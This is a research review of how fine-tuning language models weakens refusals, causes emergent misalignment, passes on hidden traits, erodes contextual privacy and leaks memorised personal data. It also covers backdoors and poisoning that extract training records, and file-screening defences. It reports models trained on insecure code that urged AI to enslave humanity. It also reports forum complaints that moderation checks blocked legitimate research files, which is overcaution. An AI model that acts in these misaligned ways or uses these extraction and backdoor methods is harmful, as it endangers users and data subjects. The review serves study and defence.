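At the last token of the request, that share was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including the most compliant. At the last input token before the answer begins, it fell to a median of 0.38 in the versions with weakened refusals, against 0.87 in the others. The information that the request is harmful is therefore still present in the weakened versions, but it fades by the point where a refusal would start. A probe can detect this information but can't show whether the model uses it. The information was also less well preserved on requests from unfamiliar sources, where the share at the end of the request dropped to 0.84 in the weakened versions.

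In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by intervening in the model. They copied activations between versions of a model from before and after benign fine-tuning, and found that the final layers largely controlled whether it refused or complied. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase halved the rate of harmful answers without retraining, which would be hard to explain if the model had forgotten what was harmful. In their worst case, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples raised the rate of harmful answers from near zero to 85.7%. They also tested whether the damage comes from a few unusual examples that conflict with the safety training. Randomly chosen examples, and examples chosen because they conflicted least, did about as much harm, so removing unusual examples from a file may not protect the model.

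Earlier work summarised in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) suggests why so little training is enough. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small part of the weights. Every Alpaca example shows the model an answer that starts by helping, so training on it directly discourages the opening words of a refusal. This can't be the whole explanation, because answers to maths problems also start by helping, and training on them mostly didn't weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues leave open which data change the model enough to weaken its safeguards.

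### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, even when the user has not asked for anything harmful. A model that refuses less, by contrast, still does only what its user asks. Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the finished study in *Nature* in January 2026. Their training data paired each request for Python code with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it.

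The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary. Some answers called for AI to enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice.

Two comparison files helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Since the second file contained the same insecure code, Betley and colleagues suggested that the original file caused misalignment because unrequested security flaws imply bad intentions.

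That comparison now looks less clear-cut. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the educational file and again found almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, by mentioning the preparation of class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under the same wording. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

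How general is emergent misalignment? Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause it, and tested them for eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before training and *r′* after, their score is

(*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

the share of the remaining room for misconduct that training used up. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, the scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B through 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models scored lowest, although newer models were not consistently safer and size made no clear difference. Qwen3.8-27B may owe its result to an unusual architecture that an adapter changes less. Ministral-3-14B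 also lost nearly seven points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been plain mistakes.

Files with the same prompts and good answers produced almost no misconduct, which supports the view that bad answers are necessary for it. But when these models were trained on the original insecure-code file, they scored an average of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, even though discrimination rose by 0.18 on the broader test. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to what another model would do.

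In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to cure it with about 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid cure largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict how badly a model would answer each question from its activations before the narrow fine-tuning, so the choice of questions affects the measured rate of misalignment. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, some stress the intent that the data imply, and others look to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues point out that nobody has been able to test these accounts against one another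 because each rests on different models and data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike the faulty code in emergent misalignment, which a careful reader could find, the training data in subliminal learning shows no sign of the trait it passes on. Cloud and colleagues described and named this effect in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it continued lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the trait and named cats as its favourite animal.

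*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that subliminal learning appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues reported that the teacher and student models have to share a base model, or at least start from closely matched ones.

A short calculation shows why that could matter when the teacher is itself a fine-tuned model. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and fine-tuning has moved the teacher's by a small amount δ. To a first approximation, the two models' outputs on any prompts differ by *J*δ, where the matrix *J* describes how outputs respond to weights. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ, with η the learning rate. The part of that movement in the teacher's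 direction is proportional to

δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = ‖*J*δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student thus moves towards the teacher, or at worst not away from it, whatever the prompts are about. If the two start from different weights, the calculation no longer holds. It also doesn't cover a teacher that gets its trait only from an instruction, as in the cat experiment, and it says nothing about how strong the effect will be.

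The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. If so, the effect is less fundamental, but customers of services that train adapters would still have reason for concern. The router firm would meet the shared-base condition if it saved its old model's answers and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them. Distilling a large model into a different, smaller one would usually not meet it. The cat experiment used lists of numbers written under instruction, which are very different from support conversations, so it doesn't show that ordinary logs carry traits in this way.

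### Privacy collapse

A support agent may give Dana Whitlock's address to a courier but not to another caller. Judging where information may properly go is called contextual privacy. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, January 2026) reported that fine-tuning on harmless-looking data can badly damage this judgement. The model then leaks information it encounters in use, even if it has memorised nothing from the training file.

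The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama-3-8B on agent tasks and memory tasks. For the agent tasks, they used the 493 scenarios in the PrivacyLens benchmark, which test whether a model passes on private details. In one, a bank manager asks for savings tips for his son's school project, and his notes contain a customer's balance. For the memory tasks, they gave the model a profile of 100 or more stored facts about a user and asked it to write a message, such as a request to a team leader. They then used another model to check whether the message revealed something that didn't belong there.

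The five training datasets contained invented office-assistant conversations, emotional conversations, real customer support exchanges, code with many debugging messages, and school maths problems. The office conversations had the strongest effect. Each request had two possible answers, one that asked permission before using other emails or files and one that used them without asking. Training GPT-4.1 on 3,000 answers of the second kind reduced its accuracy on PrivacyLens from 91.1% to 5.6%. The table gives the change relative to each model's original accuracy.

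| Training data | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant that doesn't ask | −98.1% | −47.1% |
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Debugging code | −20.2% | −18.8% |
| Customer support | −17.1% | −18.9% |

Fine-tuning on maths problems caused a change of only 1.7%. Fine-tuning on examples of unrequested help lowered accuracy on the memory task by an average of 15%. Putting up to 256 such examples in the prompt instead had no significant effect on either task.

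Two standard benchmarks did not detect the problem because neither tests whether a model can tell when a harmless-looking message contains something its recipient shouldn't see. After training on emotional or support conversations, the models' scores changed by at most 2% on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out openly malicious tasks. Their scores on a common-sense quiz held steady or improved.

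There are good reasons to doubt the largest numbers. The PrivacyLens test asked only whether it was acceptable to include the person's data, and the right answer was always no. Guessing would score about 50%, but GPT-4o mini scored 1.6% after fine-tuning on the office data, which means it said yes almost every time. It may have become worse at judging privacy, or just more likely to agree. Adding scenarios in which sharing is right would help to tell these explanations apart. The memory task, which is closer to real use, showed a much smaller effect.

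The office data was also not fully benign, since the instruction used to generate it called for "boundary-crossing" answers. Goel and colleagues write that models trained on the comparison data to ask permission lost less than 1.5%, but their table of absolute scores shows GPT-4o falling from 95.3% to 79.3% and GPT-4.1 mini from 95.5% to 82.0%. GPT-4.1 mini's relative loss was therefore 14%, not far below its 18.9% loss after training on customer support data. The contrast is clearer for GPT-4o mini, which lost about 2% after the comparison data and 17.1% after the customer support data.

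### How close these files come to a customer's own

The customer support exchanges are the closest match in these experiments to the router firm's file. They suggest a moderate loss of contextual privacy, which would matter most if the firm let its model look up customer records. The effect on refusals is harder to predict because the file is narrow, like the maths problems that mostly did no damage, but also conversational, like Dolly, which usually weakened refusals. Cao and colleagues tested no support data, so their results don't show which similarity matters.

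A second reason for caution is the choice of models. OpenAI is about to retire most of the models that these studies fine-tuned through its service, and the studies did not test GPT-5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which customers can fine-tune now. Cao and colleagues also left out reinforcement fine-tuning and make no claims about models that reason before answering. In a refusal test, harmful requests go straight to the model, whereas a company may put its own instructions and filters around it. Strangers also have many more chances to try such requests on a public support bot than on a tool that sorts incoming tickets.

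Emergent misalignment can occur even when most of the training data is good. This matters for honest customers, whose files are more likely to contain some bad answers among many good ones than to consist entirely of bad answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested such mixtures by combining insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. But when they told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate was 22.3% with just 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes for other dishes. The model then answered ordinary questions safely, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when someone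 complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

The result resembles a backdoor that nobody planted. If the router firm's staff had often told callers to switch off their firewall as a quick fix, a model trained on those conversations might pass a general safety test and behave badly only when asked about firewalls. This is an extrapolation from experiments that Dubiński and colleagues call small-scale and artificial. The poisonous recipes were deliberately dangerous, and the experiments don't show whether a model would generalise in the same way from a support agent's shortcut that is merely bad advice.

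## How fine-tuned models memorise and reveal personal data

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to disclose records it is given during use. Memorisation is a separate problem, because the model can reveal a record from its training data that nobody has put into the conversation. The router firm's training file contains Dana Whitlock's address, and strangers use the firm's chatbot. Researchers have repeatedly shown that fine-tuned models retain such details. How easily a stranger could extract them depends mostly on what the stranger already knows and on whether someone has tampered with the file or the base model.

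### Why a small file leaves traces

The model can predict much of a support conversation from the other conversations in the training file. From a few hundred examples, it learns how the firm's staff apologise, and that an address has a number, a name and a word like Lane. The other conversations don't help it predict that Dana Whitlock lives at number 14, but each pass through the file trains it to make that number more probable. It can do this only by linking the number to her name or to something else in her message.

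*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes memorisation as learning the part of each record that the other records don't explain. On this account, a model first learns what the examples share and then, if training continues, fits what is particular to each one. Once the model has learned the general pattern, repeated passes over the data therefore add mostly memorisation.

Each record also has more influence on the model when the file is small. At Microsoft's automatic batch size, each adjustment averages over nine of the router firm's 4,500 conversations. If the firm had only 500, each adjustment would use just one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested training on one example at a time. On medical cases, the model memorised as much in one pass as it did in 70 epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate. On student essays, where the personal details are a few words in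 a long text, it memorised less in one pass than in several epochs with ordinary batches.

### Extraction, exposure and membership

Extraction is the most direct measure of memorisation. If a secret consists of the tokens *s*₁ … *s*ₙ and the prompt is *c*, the chance that one sampled answer reproduces it is

*P* = *p*(*s*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*s*₂ | *c*, *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *c*, *s*₁ … *s*ₙ₋₁).

For an address of six tokens, each with probability 0.5, *P* is about 1.6%. Someone who asks 32 times has a 40% chance of seeing the address at least once. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most probable token, the address appears only if each of its tokens is the top choice. The extraction rate is the number of secrets recovered divided by the number tested, and it means little unless the prompt and the number of attempts are also reported.

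Exposure can detect a secret that the model has partly learned but doesn't yet output. Carlini and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for planted secrets, which a tester makes up and inserts into the training data. The tester lists the *N* values that the secret could have had, ranks them by the probability the trained model gives them, and computes

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ rank.

Suppose the router firm plants an invented four-digit door code in one conversation, so that *N* is 10,000, and the true code ranks fifth after training. Its exposure is

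log₂ 10,000 − log₂ 5 ≈ 13.3 − 2.3 = 11.0 bits.

Someone guessing in the order of the model's ranking would need five attempts, compared with an average of about 5,000 for blind guessing. A model that had learned nothing about the code would give an average exposure of about 1.4 bits. The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, *N*, so exposures are comparable only between tests with the same *N*. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rank each secret against up to 63 others of the same kind, which limits exposure to 6 bits.

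Membership inference starts from a complete record. The tester gives each record a score, typically based on how probable the model finds its text, and calls it a member of the training data if the score exceeds a threshold. The two rates that matter are

true positive rate = members above the threshold / all members,

false positive rate = non-members above the threshold / all non-members.

Researchers often report a membership inference attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports 66.3% on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, compared with 17.5% for the best earlier method. The attack uses the tokens that the model predicts wrongly, because even there the correct token is unusually probable if the text was in the training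 data.

The low false positive rate matters because most people are not in the file. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people with 1,000 patients at an addiction clinic, an attack with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 990 people. If it detected 66.3% of the patients, it would correctly flag 663, so 40% of those flagged would be patients. If it detected 17.5%, only 15% of those flagged would be patients. The attacker would also need the clinic's text about each person, or something close to it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) makes this point about patient records and warns that the attack would become far more worrying if it worked with much less information.

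### Names that appear only in the prompt

Supervised fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the answers. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (January 2026), Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues tested whether this protects personal data in the prompts, using data in which personal details appeared only in the inputs. Their largest real dataset held 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, which they used to train models to write follow-up plans. They then gave each model the 50 tokens that preceded a person's name in a record and checked whether it continued with the right name.

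Given only those 50 tokens, the smallest Llama model produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. In a second test, the prompt also included the first letter of the name. The table gives the number of correct completions under greedy decoding, with the number of distinct names in brackets.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
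| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The count rose in the four smallest models and fell in the three largest. The hospital records were private, so the base models were presumably guessing from the surrounding text and the first letter. The biggest rise, in Llama 3.2 1B, is also less dramatic than it looks, because the model produced 15 distinct names both before and after fine-tuning, and its total over repeated training runs averaged 46 with a standard deviation of 26.

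The base model correctly completed 3,402 names in about 30,000 synthetic financial documents. The fine-tuned model completed 3,601, but the number of distinct names fell from 1,758 to 1,720. Neither model completed any names in 2,553 pathology reports under greedy decoding.

These counts only partly show how fine-tuning changed the models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge summaries greatly raised the probabilities it gave to names in the file. How often a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in extraction counts. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate about tenfold. Szep and colleagues suspect that context and usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

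Fine-tuning can therefore expose personal data in prompts even when training doesn't target it, although a base model would also have produced most of the correct names in this experiment. The test also reflects a specific attack, in which someone with an anonymised copy of the records tries to restore the names.

### What makes memorisation worse

Dana Whitlock's address is a different case, because the support agent's answer repeats it. In September, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues published the most detailed study so far of what affects memorisation in such cases. Their main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three kinds of data. The first was student essays with labelled names, addresses and phone numbers. The collection's publishers had replaced the real details with invented ones. The second was invented job applicant files, from which the model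 learned to fill in each applicant's email, phone number and address. The third was published clinical cases, each with an invented patient number, from which the model learned to give the diagnosis.

For the applicants and the clinical cases, the researchers removed the file before testing, so the model had to produce the contact details from a name and an application number, or the diagnosis from a patient number alone. This resembles a stranger typing in Dana Whitlock's name and order number and asking where she lives.

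The researchers split each dataset in half and trained a model on each half in the same way. For a secret in the first half, they compared the two models by

log *p*(secret | first model) − log *p*(secret | second model),

averaged over the tokens of the secret. Whatever both halves teach, such as the usual form of a phone number, raises both probabilities and cancels out. What remains comes from having seen that particular record.

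Memorisation kept rising after the best epoch (the one with the lowest loss on held-out data) and levelled off at about ten times that many epochs. In 35 variants of the applicant task, training past the best epoch raised the average exposure from 2.36 to 3.60 bits. The models ranked the true value first among the alternatives 27% of the time, up from 8%. Stopping at the best epoch removed much of the memorisation but not all. On the essays, a model with a billion parameters reached its lowest held-out loss after one or two epochs, so the router firm's three epochs could already be too many.

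Memorisation was also stronger when the training file was smaller. After training for a fixed period past the best epoch, models trained on 20 applicants gave those applicants' secrets about 5,500 times the probability they gave unseen people's secrets. For models trained on 2,198 applicants, the ratio was 2.7. Models trained on smaller files didn't generally need more passes to reach the best epoch, so extra repetition can't be the whole explanation.

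In the most extreme run, a model was fine-tuned on data from 200 applicants for 425 epochs, and membership inference found 93% of the secrets at a 1% false positive rate. Few customers would train for that long. At the best epoch in the same experiment, the secrets were only 2 to 11 times as probable under the fine-tuned model as under the comparison model.

Raising the learning rate increased memorisation in 14 of 15 series of runs. The researchers scored how well the probability a model assigned to a secret distinguished training data from unseen data, with 0 meaning chance and 1 meaning perfect. Between the lowest and highest rates, the score rose from near 0 to about 0.5 on the essays, and from about 0.3 to 0.8 on the clinical cases. Models trained at higher rates memorised more even when they fitted the training data equally well, and the researchers could not explain why. Souly and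 colleagues had found that fewer poisoned examples are needed to plant a backdoor when the learning rate is higher, so a customer who raises it increases both risks.

Model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the best epoch. On the essays, the billion-parameter model memorised the most when all sizes used the same learning rate, but less than the smallest model when its learning rate was lower. Most fine-tuning services offer much larger models than these. They also often train only an adapter, which can store less information than the full set of weights trained in these runs.

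### Languages and groups of people

Two studies compared how much training data fine-tuned models reveal in different languages, and their results for Italian conflict. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned one model on financial documents in seven languages and extracted more names in English and Spanish than in German, Italian and Swedish, though the differences were mostly 2 to 4 percentage points. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025), in *The Model's Language Matters*, used 10,000 medical sentences in four languages and prompted the models with the first few words of training texts. Given five words, the Italian model reproduced more than 8,000 distinct passages, the Spanish one more than 6,000, the French one about 1,200 and the English one fewer than 1,000.

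Mishra and colleagues started from a different base model for each language, so their ranking may reflect the models as much as the languages. Szep and colleagues avoided that problem, but their documents were synthetic. The ranking also depends on the attack. In the 2025 study, English leaked least with five-word prompts but was the easiest language for membership inference, with an accuracy of 59% against 50% for French. These findings don't justify treating an Italian training file as riskier than an English one.

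The evidence on groups of people is stronger, though it comes from models that classify medical data rather than generate text. For each of seven clinical datasets, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models on random subsets and calculated how well membership inference attacks worked on each patient. The attacks did little better than chance overall but were nearly perfect for some patients.

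Under-represented groups often made up a disproportionate share of the most exposed records. In one set of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often among the most exposed 1% than in the full dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often, and patients with cancer 18% more often. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) also found higher leakage for minority subgroups in every dataset it examined, again without language models.

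An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggests how the same thing could happen in a language model. Their training set of 2,000 mostly ordinary applicant files included 20 examples whose answers were random four-digit numbers, which a model could only memorise. When a model trained on those 20 alone, its best epoch was the first, because there was nothing general to learn. When it trained on the full set, the other files kept improving the held-out loss for about ten epochs, and the model saw the 20 again in each one. One of the two models tested then reproduced the exact numbers about twice as often as when it trained on the 20 alone, and the other about seven times as often.

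Results varied widely between runs, and the effect didn't appear in a related experiment with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, which learned the main task within two epochs. If the effect does hold for a hosted model, the few people who write to the router firm in Welsh could be more exposed than everyone else, even while the firm's held-out test results look good.

### Later fine-tuning can bring data back

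A model may still retain a record that it has stopped repeating after further training. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this using 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of one company's emails. They trained models on the pairs and then on Wikipedia text, which made the addresses harder to recover. They then acted as an attacker who has the resulting model but no genuine addresses, and fine-tuned the model on its own guesses.

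In GPT-2 Medium, this raised the number of recovered addresses from 42 to 63 out of 100. Across six models with up to 4 billion parameters, the gains ranged from 6 to 21 addresses. The same adapters did not raise the number in a matching model that had never seen the 100 addresses, which produced 13 correct ones both before and after. Some addresses can evidently be guessed from the name, but the gain depended on earlier exposure to the data.

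The attacker must fine-tune the model, read the probabilities it gives to tokens, and know what kind of answer to look for. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do the first two. A customer's employee with access to a hosted service might also be able to, but Li, Chen and colleagues didn't test restricted services.

They warn that "routine model customization" can reawaken private data, a broader claim than their experiments support. They always fine-tuned the models on the task of giving an email address for a name. When the guesses came from a generic question without the people's names, recovery stayed at 41. Recovery was also much weaker for random pairs with no pattern, and almost absent after an unlearning procedure aimed at the addresses. The experiments still show that if the router firm trains this year's model on top of last year's, it can't assume that the new conversations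 have erased the old addresses.

### Asking without knowing what to ask

The 13 addresses that a model guessed without having seen them point to a weakness in much of the older evidence. If Dana Whitlock's email address is her first name, a full stop and her surname at a common provider, a model can guess it from her name alone. Counting that guess as extraction overstates what the model has memorised.

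Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how often models reproduce personal data from their training text. They tested multilingual models with up to 13 billion parameters, using personal data in 32 languages from the public web text the models had trained on. When given the text that preceded each item, the largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. In nearly all of these cases, the prompt already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit. When the researchers excluded prompts with such strong clues, recovery fell almost to zero in every language.

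They also tested what an outsider who knows nobody in the data could extract. They asked the models for lists of personal email addresses or phone numbers and sampled 20,000 answers for each language and type of data. The true positive rate stayed below 1% for every model, and the output included many generic addresses beginning with "info" or "service".

These results concern pretraining and can't be assumed to hold for fine-tuning, where the model trains on a small file several times, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. *TRAP* cites earlier studies that extracted contact details from GPT-2 and a commercial chatbot with prompts alone, and others that found higher leakage from fine-tuned models. But the main results of the three 2026 fine-tuning studies all come from tests that start with information the tester already has: the words before a name, a person's name and reference number, or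 a list of people whose email addresses are the target. These tests measure what a model retains more directly than they measure what a stranger could get by asking the router firm's chatbot for a list of customers.

Szep and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts and regard their main figures as roughly a lower bound. It is realistic to assume that an attacker knows the victim's name. An abusive former partner who wants Dana Whitlock's new address already knows her name, so a test that starts from a name is much more relevant to that threat than one that starts from 50 tokens of her record.

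### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

An attacker who can't recover training records from an ordinary model may be able to do so by poisoning its training data. *Truth Serum*, a 2022 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, showed that adding poisoned examples to a training set can make the trained model leak more about records that other people contributed. The attacker must be able to add examples to the training set and later query the model. This attack combines the risks of data poisoning and privacy loss, since the poisoned examples harm data subjects and need not change how the model answers anyone else.

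Li and colleagues write in their survey that direct access to the file is hard to assume in practice, because developers typically fine-tune on private, strictly curated data. That may be true of a hospital's research team, but it is less true of a firm that turns support logs into training files, since any caller can contribute text. Research on this route continues. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers poison that uses a topic to extract proprietary data from files with many contributors, and *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) covers targeted extraction of records that the attacker has never seen.

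In 2024, researchers described attacks that tamper with the base model instead of the training file. In the privacy backdoors of Wen and colleagues, as the survey describes them, an attacker alters a model's weights and publishes the model. After a victim fine-tunes it on private data, the attacker can work out whether particular records were in the training file by querying the result alone. The attacker needs no access to the file but must already have a candidate record to test. Feng and Tramèr went further that year and recovered training data from BERT, an older model for classifying text. Their attack required feeding arbitrary numbers into the model's first layer and reading what came out, which no ordinary user of a hosted model can do.

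Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) removed both obstacles in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They planted a backdoor in Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 examples assumed to be unknown to the attacker. Through ordinary queries, they recovered up to 76.3% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data word for word. When the attacker knew the prompts' opening words, the figure rose to 94.9%. The backdoor did not noticeably affect general performance. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on a standard knowledge test with or without it.

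The prompts came from public collections of instructions and financial questions, so the experiment doesn't measure the recovery of personal records. In a file of customer support conversations, the prompts are the customers' own messages, including their names and addresses. The attack also requires the fine-tuning software to include the prompts in the training loss. Several open-source training tools do this by default, but Mistral's service does not. Anyone who fine-tunes a provider's own model would be exposed only if the provider, or someone who broke into its systems, planted the backdoor. Anyone who uses an open-weight model also has to trust whoever published that copy.

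*MineGrad* (2026) describes an attacker who tampers with both the base model and the adapter modules that a victim might download, then reconstructs training data from gradients, the values used to adjust the model's weights. The attacker needs access to the training process, which an outside user of a hosted model normally doesn't have.

*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) instead hides the attack in the code that comes with a model's weights. When the victim runs this code during fine-tuning, the code makes the model memorise passwords, access keys and similar strings, which are usually too rare and too random for other extraction methods to find. The attacker then recovers them using only queries to the model. The attack threatens companies that download a model and train it on their own machines, often because they believe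 that keeping their data in-house makes it safe. A fine-tuning service that uses its own code for the model would not run the attacker's version.

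## Filtering poisoned examples and limiting their effect in training

When a fine-tuning service supplies its own base model and training code, an attacker's main remaining target is the training file. The router firm can check that file before uploading it, and the provider can check it again before training. If poisoned examples get past both checks, changes to the training run can still weaken their effect.

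### Where each line came from

The firm can check whether a file of examples has changed without examining its content. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns the file into a short string of characters, which is practically certain to change if anyone alters a single letter. The firm can record this hash when its reviewer approves the file and compute it again just before upload. If the two hashes differ, someone edited the file in between. The reviewer should also sign the hash with a private key, because a person who can alter the file may be able to replace the recorded hash too. A signed list of hashes, one for each line of the file, lets the firm see which lines changed.

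This catches an insider who edits approved examples, but not poison that the reviewer missed. To limit the effect of missed poison, the firm needs a record of who supplied each line. It can then cap the number of lines it accepts from each account, and remove all of an account's lines if one turns out to be malicious. If a backdoor takes about 50 examples, a limit of five per account forces the attacker to open about ten accounts, which is inconvenient but not hard. Data from public sites may come without this record. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, notes that developers of coding models often collect fine-tuning data automatically from sites such as GitHub and rarely check it systematically for security.

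Removing duplicates stops an attacker who submits the same complaint 50 times. Exact copies have the same hash, so a script can keep one and drop the rest. To find near-copies, the script can break each text into overlapping runs of three words and compute

*J* = runs that both texts contain / distinct runs in either text.

A 22-word message has 20 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters three of them, so *J* is 17/23, or 0.74. A filter that drops pairs above 0.8 would miss this pair. A lower threshold risks dropping honest conversations from support logs, because staff paste the same standard replies into hundreds of them.

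### Moderation classifiers and Microsoft's data evaluation

A moderation classifier scores one text at a time for harmfulness. Microsoft runs such a check on every training file for the OpenAI models it hosts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity level, the training job fails and the customer gets a message such as "The provided training data failed RAI [responsible AI] checks", followed by the categories. Microsoft doesn't charge for the failed job.

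The document doesn't give the severity level. Microsoft's general content filters grade text as safe, low, medium or high, and *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* gives medium as the default threshold for live prompts and answers. The threshold for training files may be different. Customers can't change it, and any custom filter settings for their deployed models don't apply to training files.

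The check finds only material that fits its four categories. Advice to switch off a firewall fits none of them, and neither does Dana Whitlock's address. The check targets customers who upload openly harmful material, and it does little to protect an honest customer whose contributors have slipped in bad advice.

Classifiers can miss even openly harmful examples. In a test reported in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard flagged 87 of 100.

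### Customers whose files were refused

Complaints on the providers' forums give some idea of the problems false alarms cause. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a file that Microsoft refused because 70 lines were flagged as "violence". Her organisation was building a classifier and called those lines essential. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the content filters on its deployed models, but that approval did not affect the training check.

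In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (2024), Cohen described a fine-tuning file that included dialogue from films and television. He removed every conversation that OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged, but Microsoft still rejected the rest for violence without identifying the lines at fault. In *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA* (2025), Lin reported that Microsoft's check classified most of her ordinary-looking images as CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, although the same files had passed a month earlier. A support moderator replied that the rules had probably become stricter and advised her to remove the images.

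OpenAI's own check has drawn similar complaints. An academic training GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse started the thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* after OpenAI refused the training file. Support staff advised removing the problematic examples, but that would have made the results impossible to compare with earlier ones. The researcher then tried a public benchmark of political tweets, and OpenAI refused that too. Another customer in the thread removed 17 of about 900 examples that the public tool had flagged, but the file was still refused. In another thread with the same title, a customer cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before it passed. In *Mental health training data warning*, a student reported the same problem with 800 examples that included people's accounts of their mental health.

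The safety check could also give inconsistent results. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, a customer ran two jobs at the same time on the same data, except that the instructions were labelled as coming from the "system" in one and the "developer" in the other. Only one of the jobs finished, and the other failed the safety check.

These accounts can't show how often providers refuse legitimate files, because people whose files pass have no reason to post and nobody else on the forums could inspect the data. But posters repeatedly complain that files failed after the public tool had cleared them. OpenAI's error message suggests one reason, since it refers to "too many examples" that break the rules and, separately, to files that attempt to produce forbidden outputs. A customer who tests lines one by one doesn't know either threshold. Refusals are a particular problem for people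 who study abuse, politics or mental illness, because their models have to learn from the kind of text the classifiers are built to flag.

### Looking for unusual text

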